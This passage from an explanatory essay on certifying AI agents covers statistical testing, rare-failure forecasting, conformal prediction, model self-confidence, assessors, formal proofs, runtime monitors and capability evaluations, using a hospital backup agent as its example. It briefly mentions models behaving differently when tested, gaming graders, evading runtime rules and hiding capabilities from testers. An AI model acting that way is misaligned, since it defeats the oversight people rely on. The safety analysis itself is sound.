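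They also calculated how likely a system with a clean record is to keep working, as judged by someone who starts with no opinion about its failure rate. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the chance of another failure-free period as long as the first is only 50%. By the same formula, after 10,000 clean jobs the backup agent has a 99.5% chance of completing the next 50 without failure and a 50% chance of completing the next 10,000.

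Cars have a less demanding target, but showing that they meet it still takes an impractical amount of testing. *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars are no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles could support a claim about them.

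Testers can give a software agent jobs much faster than it receives them in use, which makes it easier to test in this respect than an aircraft or a car. Butler and Finelli calculated that about 16 months of testing could show that a system meets the one-in-a-billion target if it receives one input a day in use and testers can check ten inputs a second. They set this case aside because flight control software receives many inputs every second. But the backup agent gets only 50 jobs a day, and its maker can run thousands of simulated jobs in parallel. At ten cents each, 30 million runs would cost $3 million, which a large vendor could afford.

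Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made very extensive simulated tests feasible. The main doubts then concern the simulation and the method of judging results. A person or program has to decide, 30 million times, whether the agent deleted a record that a ward still needed. If an automatic grader misses one harmful deletion in ten at random, the upper bound on the failure rate only rises from 3/n to about 3.3/n. But if the grader relies on the same list of duplicates as the agent, it will miss every harmful deletion that results from an error in that list, and runs with no recorded failures will give no bound on how often such deletions happen.

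### What knowledge of the design can add

The rule of three uses only the test results. In a December 2025 mailing-list thread, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had revisited the RAND problem with colleagues objected that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions. The researcher thought it more realistic to ask how much support test driving adds to the claims a developer could already make.

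An assessor can answer this question with Bayesian statistics by giving each possible failure rate a prior probability, then updating these probabilities with the test results. But few assessors could justify a probability for every possible rate, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience may be more optimistic than they realise. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains **conservative Bayesian inference**, in which the assessor only claims that the failure rate is below some value g with probability θ, and sets a lower limit on the rate to account for things like mechanical breakdowns. Of all the priors that fit these claims, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence after testing.

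With a clean record, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at g and the rest just above p, the rate the company wants to claim. After n clean runs, the confidence that the rate is no higher than p is

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

If the company wants to claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, the rule of three requires 300,000 runs without a failure. If the authority is already 90% confident that the rate is below one in a million, about 83,000 are enough. If it is only 50% confident, the company needs about 327,000, so the prior evidence saves no testing.

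Conservative inference also requires more testing than other approaches when failures occur during tests. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers autonomous cars that have caused 43 deaths and finds that the method needs 10 to 20 times as many miles to support the same claim.

A developer's record is weaker support for 90% confidence before testing than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, and the assessor started with no opinion about it, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successful projects out of ten give 92%, but only if the new project closely resembles the old ones, and software engineers have no accepted way to measure that resemblance. The prior evidence also has to be separate from the test results, or the assessor will count the same runs twice.

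The best prior evidence is an argument that some kinds of failure cannot happen. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor, which cannot explode like a bomb because its core doesn't contain enough fissile material. This argument is much stronger than a calculation that a dangerous arrangement of the material is improbable. A comparable safeguard for the backup agent would be a storage system that keeps every deleted file recoverable for 90 days, whatever the agent does. Engineers can check this safeguard without understanding the AI model.

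Evidence about the model itself is harder to get. Bloomfield and Rushby think that current methods, such as random tests and deliberate attempts to cause failures, provide "very low confidence", because nobody understands in detail how these systems work. Even traditional engineering arguments deserve some suspicion, since Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, notes that expensive analyses supporting claims of very improbable accidents are often wrong. An authority should therefore probably be slow to accept a company's 90% figure.

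### When a clean record misleads

The rule of three assumes that tests are independent, which often isn't true of AI tests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 responses from each model, but to only 90 prompts. If all 9,000 of a model's responses had been safe, the rule would give a bound of about 1 in 3,000 for those prompts. For new prompts of the same sort, the bound could be as weak as 1 in 30. Some prompts may trigger failure every time and others never, in which case the sample size is 90. A company that runs 100 simulated hospitals 100 times each has the same problem.

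The tests also have to resemble actual use, because the failure rate depends on the mix of jobs. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system may be far more reliable at one site than another. Testers can partly correct for this if they know how the tests differ from use. If no kind of job is more than k times as common in the hospital as in the tests, the hospital's failure rate is at most k times the rate in the tests. Suppose jobs involving a volume that staff renamed the same day make up 1 in 100,000 test jobs but 1 in 1,000 jobs at the hospital. Then k is at least 100, and a bound of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate in the tests gives a bound of only 1 in 1,000 or worse for the hospital. If the tests include no such jobs, they provide no bound for them. A model that can distinguish tests from real use may also behave differently in each, even when the jobs are identical.

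A third assumption is that the system stays the same. If the company finds a failure on run 200,000 and retrains the model to fix it, it can't just continue the count. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be a long series of runs without a failure. A supplier that updates its model every two months would have to restart the count six times a year. At ten cents a run, the testing would cost $180,000 a year for a claim of 1 failure in 100,000 runs, and $18 million for a claim of 1 in 10 million.

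Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody is trying to make the system fail. If one file name in a billion causes the agent to wipe a volume, 30 million random tests will probably miss it, but an attacker who discovers the name can use it every time. The failure rate on ordinary jobs is therefore little use for judging the risk from attackers. A more useful measure is how much effort they would need to find an input that makes the system fail.

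### Copies of one model fail together

A hospital might run a second copy of the agent to check the first. If each copy failed once in 100,000 jobs and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same job once in ten billion jobs.

Software engineers tried something similar decades ago, with separate teams writing programs to the same specification. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 such programs on a million inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input on which one program fails is probably a hard one, and another program is more likely to fail on it too.

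In symbols, let h be the chance that a copy fails on a given job, which varies from job to job and averages p. If the copies differ only by chance, both fail with probability

average of h² = p² + variance of h.

If h is the same for every job, the variance is zero and the second copy is as useful as the hospital hoped. But suppose the agent always fails on renamed volumes, which make up one job in 100,000, and never fails otherwise. Then h is either 0 or 1, the average of h² equals p, and the second copy catches none of the failures. Copies of one model can catch each other's random slips, but they have the same internal parameters, so they fail on the same kinds of job. A different company's model would probably do better, but Bloomfield and Rushby caution that it's very difficult to quantify how much such diversity helps.

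Testing can't easily show whether programs fail independently, either. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. They fail together about a thousand times as often as they would if their failures were independent, yet a century of testing would probably not reveal this.

Shared blind spots also cause failures to happen in clusters. At one failure per 100,000 jobs, 400 hospitals would together have one about every five days. The long-run rate would be the same if all 400 lost records on a single night every five and a half years, because a storage company's update had renamed volumes everywhere. An insurer would find the clustered failures much harder to cope with, and a year without failures would be weak evidence about whether such a night was coming.

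### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Pass-or-fail tests discard information about near misses. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query may produce a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of the harmful answer the query's **elicitation probability**. Researchers can estimate it by running the query many times. For a specific answer, they can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to each successive word.

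The method extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a test set to the riskiest ones that a much larger deployment will contain. It converts each elicitation probability q into a score, ψ = −log(−log q). Extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, then

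log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it. Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the line stays straight, it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, to 2.25 at 10,000 queries and about 1.7 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should then produce the harmful answer about 2% of the time. A tester who ran 1,000 queries once each would probably have seen no harmful answers.

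To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated large sets of queries that asked for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to predict the highest among 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

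The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, though, so even these errors may have made little practical difference. In a smaller experiment that sampled full answers, the method predicted whether the riskiest query would produce harmful content more than half the time, and 75% of its predictions were correct.

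These forecasts assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and that attackers don't adapt to the model. The experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test set, while the most popular models process billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to such numbers, but it can do so only if the line stays straight well beyond the range anyone has checked.

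*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains when the line would mislead. Several common distributions don't produce a straight line. And if some kind of task is common enough to appear in deployment but too rare to appear in the test set, the line describes only the other tasks, and the forecast may be far too low. Renamed volumes are an example, because 1,000 ordinary jobs would include no near misses hinting at the problem. The method is therefore better suited to failures whose likelihood rises gradually across queries than to failures confined to a rare kind of task.

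Other researchers have worked on measuring small probabilities with less computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which generates harmful answers more often than the model normally would and then corrects the estimate for this. If F is the share of queries whose risk is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a risk above it is 1 − Fⁿ. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but keeps shifting computation towards half-finished answers that seem likely to end in failure.

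Even with better measurements, evaluators still have to extrapolate. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes checking how well the assumed curve fits and whether the result changes when analysts move the threshold for what counts as extreme. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) would let evaluators penalise underestimates and overestimates differently. That seems right for safety work, because an underestimate can hide a real danger, while an overestimate may waste auditors' time.

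### Two agents with the same failure rate

Suppose the company completes 300,000 varied, realistic runs without a failure, and the authority accepts that the agent fails in at most one job in 100,000. An agent that is just as likely to fail on one job as on any other could have a failure rate this low, and so could an agent that fails only on renamed volumes.

A clean record can't show whether an agent slips at random or fails only on certain jobs, but the difference matters to the technician who is about to approve tonight's job. If the agent slips at random, nothing she could learn about the job would change the odds. If it fails only on renamed volumes, she could call the ward and find out whether tonight's job involves one. If testers see a failure, they should rerun the same job a hundred times. An agent that fails every time has a blind spot, and the company can start looking for what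 sets that job apart.

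## Can anyone predict what a system will do in a single case?

If the technician learns that tonight's job involves a renamed volume, she should hold it. Usually, though, what she learns will be less decisive. Suppose the vendor's records show that the agent has destroyed a needed record in one of every 100,000 jobs overall, one of every 2,000 jobs on a certain manufacturer's storage, and one of every million jobs that delete fewer than 100 files. Tonight's job would delete 60 files from that manufacturer's storage. The vendor has records of only 300 such small jobs on that storage. None of them destroyed a needed record, but by the rule of three this only rules out a rate above about 1 in 100. So the risk tonight could be any of the vendor's three rates, depending on which past jobs she compares tonight's job with.

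Philosophers call this the **reference class problem**. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability, not just the view that probabilities are frequencies. Someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which frequencies should guide the belief. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that changing the interpretation doesn't help, because the hard part is working out which objective facts should constrain the belief.

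*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) retells a well-known puzzle about a rodeo. Of the 1,000 people who attended, only 10 paid. Nine of the ten former Boy Scouts there paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if we class him with everyone, 10% with the Scouts and 33% with the Canadians.

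(In this version the numbers happen to settle the matter. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven people who paid, unless one person was both, and only ten paid. So Alfred paid. We get this answer from an argument about how the groups fit together, and no choice of reference class would have supplied it.)

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when people make many predictions. Suppose two forecasting models have passed every check so far, but for a group of 20,000 jobs the predicted risk is 1 in 100 under one model and 1 in 1,000 under the other. The first implies about 200 failures and the second about 20. Once the jobs have run, the number of failures will show that at least one model is wrong about this group, and its maker can correct it. Two well-tested models therefore can't go on disagreeing widely about a large share of cases. This helps an insurer that covers 400 hospitals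 much more than it helps the technician, because agreement between models doesn't make their prediction right for one job, and there may be too few jobs like hers to test it.

### Guarantees on average and for each case

Statisticians have a precise version of the same difficulty. It concerns **conformal prediction**, a way to put an honest margin of error around almost any forecast. Suppose a nurse asks the backup agent to restore some files, and a program estimates how long this will take. The simplest conformal method has four steps:

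1. Fit any forecasting model to some past restores.
2. Use it to forecast 99 other past restores, and record how far off each forecast was.
3. Sort these errors and take the 90th smallest, say 6 minutes.
4. Give each new forecast with that margin, for example "20 minutes, give or take 6".

If the new restore comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere among all 100, so the chance that it is among the smallest 90 is at least 90%. This holds however bad the forecasting model is, though a bad model will have a wide margin.

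The guarantee is an average over restores. Suppose nine tenths of them come from disk and one tenth from an old tape archive, and the stated range is right for 95% of the first kind and 45% of the second. Then

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%,

and the program has kept its promise, although a nurse who needs files from tape gets a range that is wrong more often than it is right. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give a medical example. A doctor's forecasts of how far a drug will lower blood pressure could be right for 95% of patients overall and for none of those under 25.

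*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) and *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) prove that no useful method can guarantee 90% for every individual case without assumptions about the data. If the forecast is a number, such as minutes, the range has to be infinitely wide. If it is a label, Vovk's theorem implies that each possible label must be in the answer nearly every time. For example, a program that labels jobs "safe" or "harmful" and promises to be right 95% of the time for each job must include "safe" in at least 95% of its answers and "harmful" in at least 95%. At least 90% of its answers will therefore be "safe or harmful".

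A job that never recurs exactly has no track record of its own. Unless we assume that similar jobs turn out similarly, the outcome could change abruptly at this job, and a method that has to be right even then can only make a noncommittal prediction. The theorems don't apply to cases that recur exactly, because a program can collect many examples of each one.

Barber and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, that the guarantee hold for every group that makes up at least a tenth of cases. A crude method can meet it by being right 99% of the time overall, though its margins would be much wider. Even if all the errors fell in one such group, the method would still be right for 90% of that group. The researchers proved that essentially no method does better if the groups can be chosen without restriction.

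Naming the groups in advance does work. Lei and Wasserman divide the cases into regions and give a guarantee for each, and Vovk does the same for chosen categories. A hospital could ask for a 90% guarantee for restores from disk and another for restores from tape, and would need at least nine past restores of each kind. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) lists several such compromises that researchers have since developed.

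One of them suits safety well because it gives a separate guarantee for each true outcome. Of the jobs that really would do harm, the program would call no more than 5% simply "safe". But it needs examples of harm to learn from, and until it has 19 of them, it can never leave "harmful" out of an answer. If an agent rarely fails, testers would probably have to construct these examples, and they could only construct failures they had thought of. People also can't ask for a guarantee about renamed volumes unless they have noticed that these form a group.

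These theorems apply to methods that assume nothing, so they don't rule out prediction for a single case. Vovk mentions that useful guarantees for each case exist if the data follow a simple linear model with normally distributed errors. Someone who knows something about how a system works can say more about a single case than they could from past averages alone, but the prediction then depends on that knowledge being correct.

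### Asking a model how sure it is

A language model can state the probability that its answer is right, which is a prediction about the single case. A model is **well calibrated** if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it says 80%. It **discriminates** well if its stated probabilities tend to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. An agent that succeeds at 35% of its tasks and says "35%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated probabilities don't help anyone decide which tasks to hold back.

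The better models judge quite well whether their answers to short questions are right. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser.

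The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, so it would have scored about 0.143 by giving 82.7% as its confidence every time. Its actual score was clearly better, which means its confidence carried information about particular questions. However, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites broad evaluations that found systematic overconfidence, large effects from the wording of the prompt, and no method of asking for confidence that was always best.

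Agents that work through long tasks have done much worse. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. They asked each model to estimate its chance of success before the work began, and again after showing it the finished code.

| Model | Average chance stated after the work | Actual success rate | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
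|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished code didn't improve the models' predictions and may have made them worse. With only 100 tasks, the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance, but they are in the same direction for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code draws attention away from how hard the task was. Agreement between the models didn't make their predictions reliable either. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction, success or failure, for 87% of tasks, and were right in only 13% of those cases.

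Overconfidence is the easier fault to fix, because anyone with a record of past tasks can learn to read GPT-5.2-Codex's "73%" as 35%. Telling the model to look for bugs before answering lowered its estimates by about the same amount for good code as for bad, which simple rescaling could also have done. The other two models' estimates fell further on bad code, which is more promising, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

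Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether experiencing failure helps models judge which tasks they can do. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts, each of which the model had an even chance of being able to do, that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline about half and made money, mainly by becoming more cautious rather than by getting better at recognizing which contracts it could do. All the models chose fairly rationally given their own estimates of success, so the problem was the estimates. Newer and larger models generally weren't better at telling which tasks they could do, although newer and larger Claude models tended to be.

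A model that can estimate when it is likely to be wrong could decline hard cases. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested whether models decline to answer, using more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, some of them mathematics problems with a necessary fact removed. Models often answered anyway, including those trained to reason at length. The models in all these experiments have stronger successors, so a vendor should measure its own current model. It should use its own kind of task, since good calibration on quiz questions seems to be weak evidence about how a model will behave when deleting files overnight.

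### Predicting one model with another

Another approach is to use an **assessor**, a separate program that examines a task and predicts whether a given model will succeed at it. This doesn't rely on the model's own estimate of whether it will succeed. A hospital could run an assessor before each job and hold the jobs it marks as risky.

In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) argue that a system with predictable failures can be safer than one that fails less often but at random. They trained simple assessors for 41 language models on one set of exam questions. Most assessors predicted failures only slightly better than chance, and a few reached an AUROC near 0.7.

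They also measured the share of questions a user could keep after rejecting those an assessor marked as likely failures. With a tolerance of 20% wrong answers, the best combinations of model and assessor kept a good share, as expected given that the best model was right 75% of the time without any rejections. At 10% the share dropped sharply, and at tolerances stricter than 5% it was close to zero for every combination. The shares were even lower on a different set of questions. The backup agent's certificate has a much stricter tolerance of 0.001%.

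Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, got better results by describing tasks in terms that people can understand. Their **demand profile** rates a question on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of social science and how unusual the question is. A language model uses written rubrics to score the question from 0 to 5 or more on each scale. Testing a model on many scored questions gives a profile of its abilities on the same scales. If a question demands level 4 on some scale and the model's ability there is 2, the model will probably fail, and that gap explains why.

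To make predictions, they trained a standard statistical classifier on these scores and a measure of how easy each answer is to guess. They tested it on 15 models and about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks, and compared it with two assessors that worked from the text of the question. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted toward stronger models.

| Assessor uses | Familiar kinds of question | New tasks | New benchmarks |
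|---|---|---|---|
| Demand profiles | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| A language model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Simple numerical summaries of the text | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

On familiar questions the demand profiles predicted no better than the trained language model. They did better on unfamiliar ones, where a forecast is most useful, but given one success and one failure from a new benchmark, they still ranked the pair wrongly about a quarter of the time. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the study, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on familiar questions to 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues blame gaps in the training questions, including a shortage of very hard ones, and expect broader coverage to help. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web page about the method, gives a higher figure of about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 paper, 0.88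 is GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar questions, not the share of predictions that were correct, and its AUROC on new tasks is 0.85.

The forecasts were more accurate for overall success rates than for single questions. On new benchmarks, the predicted chances differed from the actual success rates by about four percentage points on average. So a buyer can already use demand profiles to predict fairly well how a model will do on a new batch of work, but less well which items it will get wrong.

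Researchers have extended the idea to agents. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, borrow a formula from the design of school exams. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies its tools and instructions, and

chance of success = σ(model's ability + scaffold's ability − task's difficulty),

where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. They estimate the difficulty of an untried task from its description, the code it concerns and its tests, and their predictions beat simple averages.

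*Model or Scaffold?* (2026) shows where such formulas get their predictive power. For new pairings of a familiar model with a familiar scaffold, the formula missed the overall success rate by 7.4 percentage points, no better than the average of the same model's other runs (7.2). When either the model or the scaffold was new, the error rose to 11.2 points. Within a run, the formula could rank tasks only by their general difficulty. The AUROC of 0.937 in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) also calls for caution, because it measures how well the formula fits results that the researchers already had.

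This is a serious limitation for safety. Under the formula, if one agent finds job A harder than job B, every agent does. The formula therefore can't represent one agent's blind spot, such as the trouble with renamed volumes, where the job looks easy and other agents do it without difficulty.

Rare harms are also harder to flag than common failures. Suppose an assessor for the backup agent catches 90% of harmful jobs and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, which is better than any result above on unfamiliar tasks. Without confirmation, the agent does harm in one job in 500, so 100,000 jobs include 200 harmful ones. The assessor flags 180 of these and 4,990 harmless ones. At 50 jobs a day, the technician would have only two or three flagged jobs to examine instead of 50, and about one in 29 of those flagged would be harmful. But 20 harmful jobs would go through unexamined. That is one in every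 5,000 jobs, twenty times the rate in the certificate.

### What a proof can settle

All these methods generalise from past cases. A **formal proof** instead uses a program's text and some stated assumptions to show that every possible run has a certain property. That includes tonight's run, so nobody has to decide which class of cases it belongs to.

People sometimes object that Rice's theorem makes it impossible to predict what a system will do in a single case. The theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what programs do rather than how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has the property.

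No checker can always determine whether a program will ever delete a hospital's records. If one existed, we could take any program P that has no access to the records and write a new program that first runs P and then deletes them. The new program would delete the records only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for every program.

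Although the theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs, people can still prove things about a particular program, especially one that engineers wrote with the proof in mind. In 2009 an Australian team completed a computer-checked proof that the C code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification says.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes to bring this standard to AI. Above some threshold of risk or capability, developers would have to show that their system is safe, with evidence strong enough to justify high confidence. The proposal has three parts:

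- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that world model, or a proven limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Critics reply that such a proof is only as good as its model of the world. Suppose somebody proves that the backup agent never deletes a file unless an identical copy exists at the second site. The proof might assume that a volume's name always refers to the same volume. If a ward renames one, the theorem still holds for the model, but the model no longer matches the hospital. The seL4 proof also assumed, for example, that the hardware works correctly. The specification can also fail to capture what the hospital wants. Nobody can write "never delete a record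 that a ward still needs" in mathematics, so the engineers would have to substitute something like "never delete a record less than ten years old", and a ward might still need a patient's older scan.

Supporters can fairly answer that every safety claim depends on assumptions about the world, and that written assumptions are easier to criticise than unstated ones. A reviewer who reads "names are permanent" in a list of assumptions may well object. The world model can also include fewer assumptions, for instance by allowing names to change at any moment, though the proof will then be harder to find.

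The critics are therefore more convincing about some properties than others. To prove that every deleted file remains recoverable for 90 days, engineers need an accurate model of a storage system, which other engineers designed and documented. Proving that a chatbot's advice won't harm a patient would require a model of the patient. Better tools for writing proofs will make it easier to prove things about storage systems, but they can't supply the missing facts about patients.

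### Limits that hold whatever the model does

The recoverable copy suggests a more modest strategy of leaving the AI model unpredictable and restricting what its actions can do. A **runtime check** examines each action during use and accepts it, refuses it or passes it to someone else. The simplest checks are permission limits. For example, the hospital's storage system could block the agent from deleting more than 200 files a night or touching any volume renamed in the past week. Engineers can test or even prove that a short piece of code enforces these rules. This supports a limited instance-level claim that the agent will delete at most 200 files tonight, though nobody can predict which ones.

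Simple limits aren't enough for a machine that can't just stop. Control engineers sometimes use a design called Simplex, in which a complicated controller normally runs the machine, a simple verified one stands by as a fallback, and a monitor switches to the fallback while it can still keep things safe. Take a warehouse robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second and brakes that slow it by 2 metres per second every second. From top speed it needs

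v² / (2b) = 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre

to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot may travel another 0.2 metres before the monitor reacts. So the monitor applies the brakes whenever something is within 1.2 metres ahead. However strange a route the AI planner chooses, the robot won't run into a stationary shelf, provided that the sensors detect it and the brakes work as described. On a wet floor that halved the braking force, the robot would need 2.2 metres, and the proven rule would let it hit the shelf. The world model is smaller here than in a full proof of safety, but it hasn't gone away.

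The backup agent's fallback could be a short program that copies new records and deletes nothing. This is safe only while the disks have room for new backups. If those take 200 gigabytes a night and the hospital needs two weeks to install more storage, the monitor has to switch to the fallback and raise the alarm while at least 2.8 terabytes are free. Otherwise, the disks could fill up before the new storage is installed.

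Runtime checks have gaps that better engineering won't entirely close. They can enforce only rules that a program can evaluate at the time, and a program can't determine whether a ward still needs a record. A series of actions can do harm even if each one is allowed. Checking actions also doesn't detect a failure to act, so the hospital needs a separate test that last night's backup exists and opens. The agent must have no means of changing the rules, which is harder to ensure if its job includes managing the system that enforces them. Some outputs do harm as soon as someone reads them. A permission limit can stop an agent from sending a message to an outside address, but it can't detect wrong advice in a permitted message.

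Limits also have a drawback. If the agent may delete only 200 files a night and the hospital needs to clear 5,000, the staff will ask for a higher limit, and each increase lets the agent wrongly delete more files in one night. Keeping deleted files for 90 days avoids much of this conflict, because the agent can delete freely and its mistakes can still be reversed. The hospital then doesn't have to predict whether the agent will make a mistake tonight, but it does have to know whether someone will notice a mistake within 90 days. Someone probably will if the records belong to a patient on the ward, but a scan that no doctor looks for until a check-up a year later will be gone by then.

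## What do tests of capability show about a model's safety?

Storage limits and recoverable copies protect a hospital whatever the AI model inside its backup agent does. Developers of the most capable models have also argued that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause a particular kind of harm. If they are right, nobody has to predict what the model will do each time it runs, because it can't cause that harm. Their evidence comes from capability evaluations, in which testers try to get the best performance they can from a model.

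### From tasks to a threshold

An evaluation usually begins with a question too broad to test directly, such as whether a model could do a software engineer's job or help someone attack a computer network. Testers replace it with tasks that have clear pass marks. They can measure performance on those tasks quite precisely, but whether the results answer the original question depends on how well the tasks represent it. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls how well they do so the test's validity.

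The nonprofit METR tests AI models, mostly on software tasks. The procedure in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* runs roughly as follows:

1. Testers connect the model to a scaffold and try it on a small development set of tasks. They pick the scaffold that suits it best and fix failures that have nothing to do with its ability. This work is called **elicitation**, and it can also include better prompts and further training.
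2. They run the model on a separate, larger test set, with six attempts at each task and a limit on time and computation.
3. They look for runs in which the model earned the mark without really doing the task, and people decide how to rescore those runs.

If testers used one set for both purposes, they might tune the scaffold to the tasks they were about to grade.

A score means little without a comparison. METR compares a system's performance with the time skilled people needed for the same tasks. Developers and regulators often set a threshold that triggers action. In an example from Song and colleagues, a system that can substantially help people carry out cyberattacks may count as an unacceptable risk. A score is also specific to the setup tested, so Carro and colleagues count the model's version, settings, tools and computing budget as part of what testers evaluate.

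### Success proves more than failure

A model can do a task if some way of eliciting it works. With e for a choice of prompts, tools and further training,

model M can do task T if there is an e such that M, elicited with e, succeeds at T.

A single success shows that the model can do the task, provided that it really did the task and didn't guess or exploit a flaw in the grading. A failure shows only that the testers' method of getting the model to do the task didn't work. To show that the model can't do the task, they would have to know that every other method fails too, including methods nobody has invented yet.

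In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds, because testers have no principled way to tell when they have brought out everything the model can do. In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo completed only 5% of one kind of task on a security benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it completed 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. An authority that had relied on the first result would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

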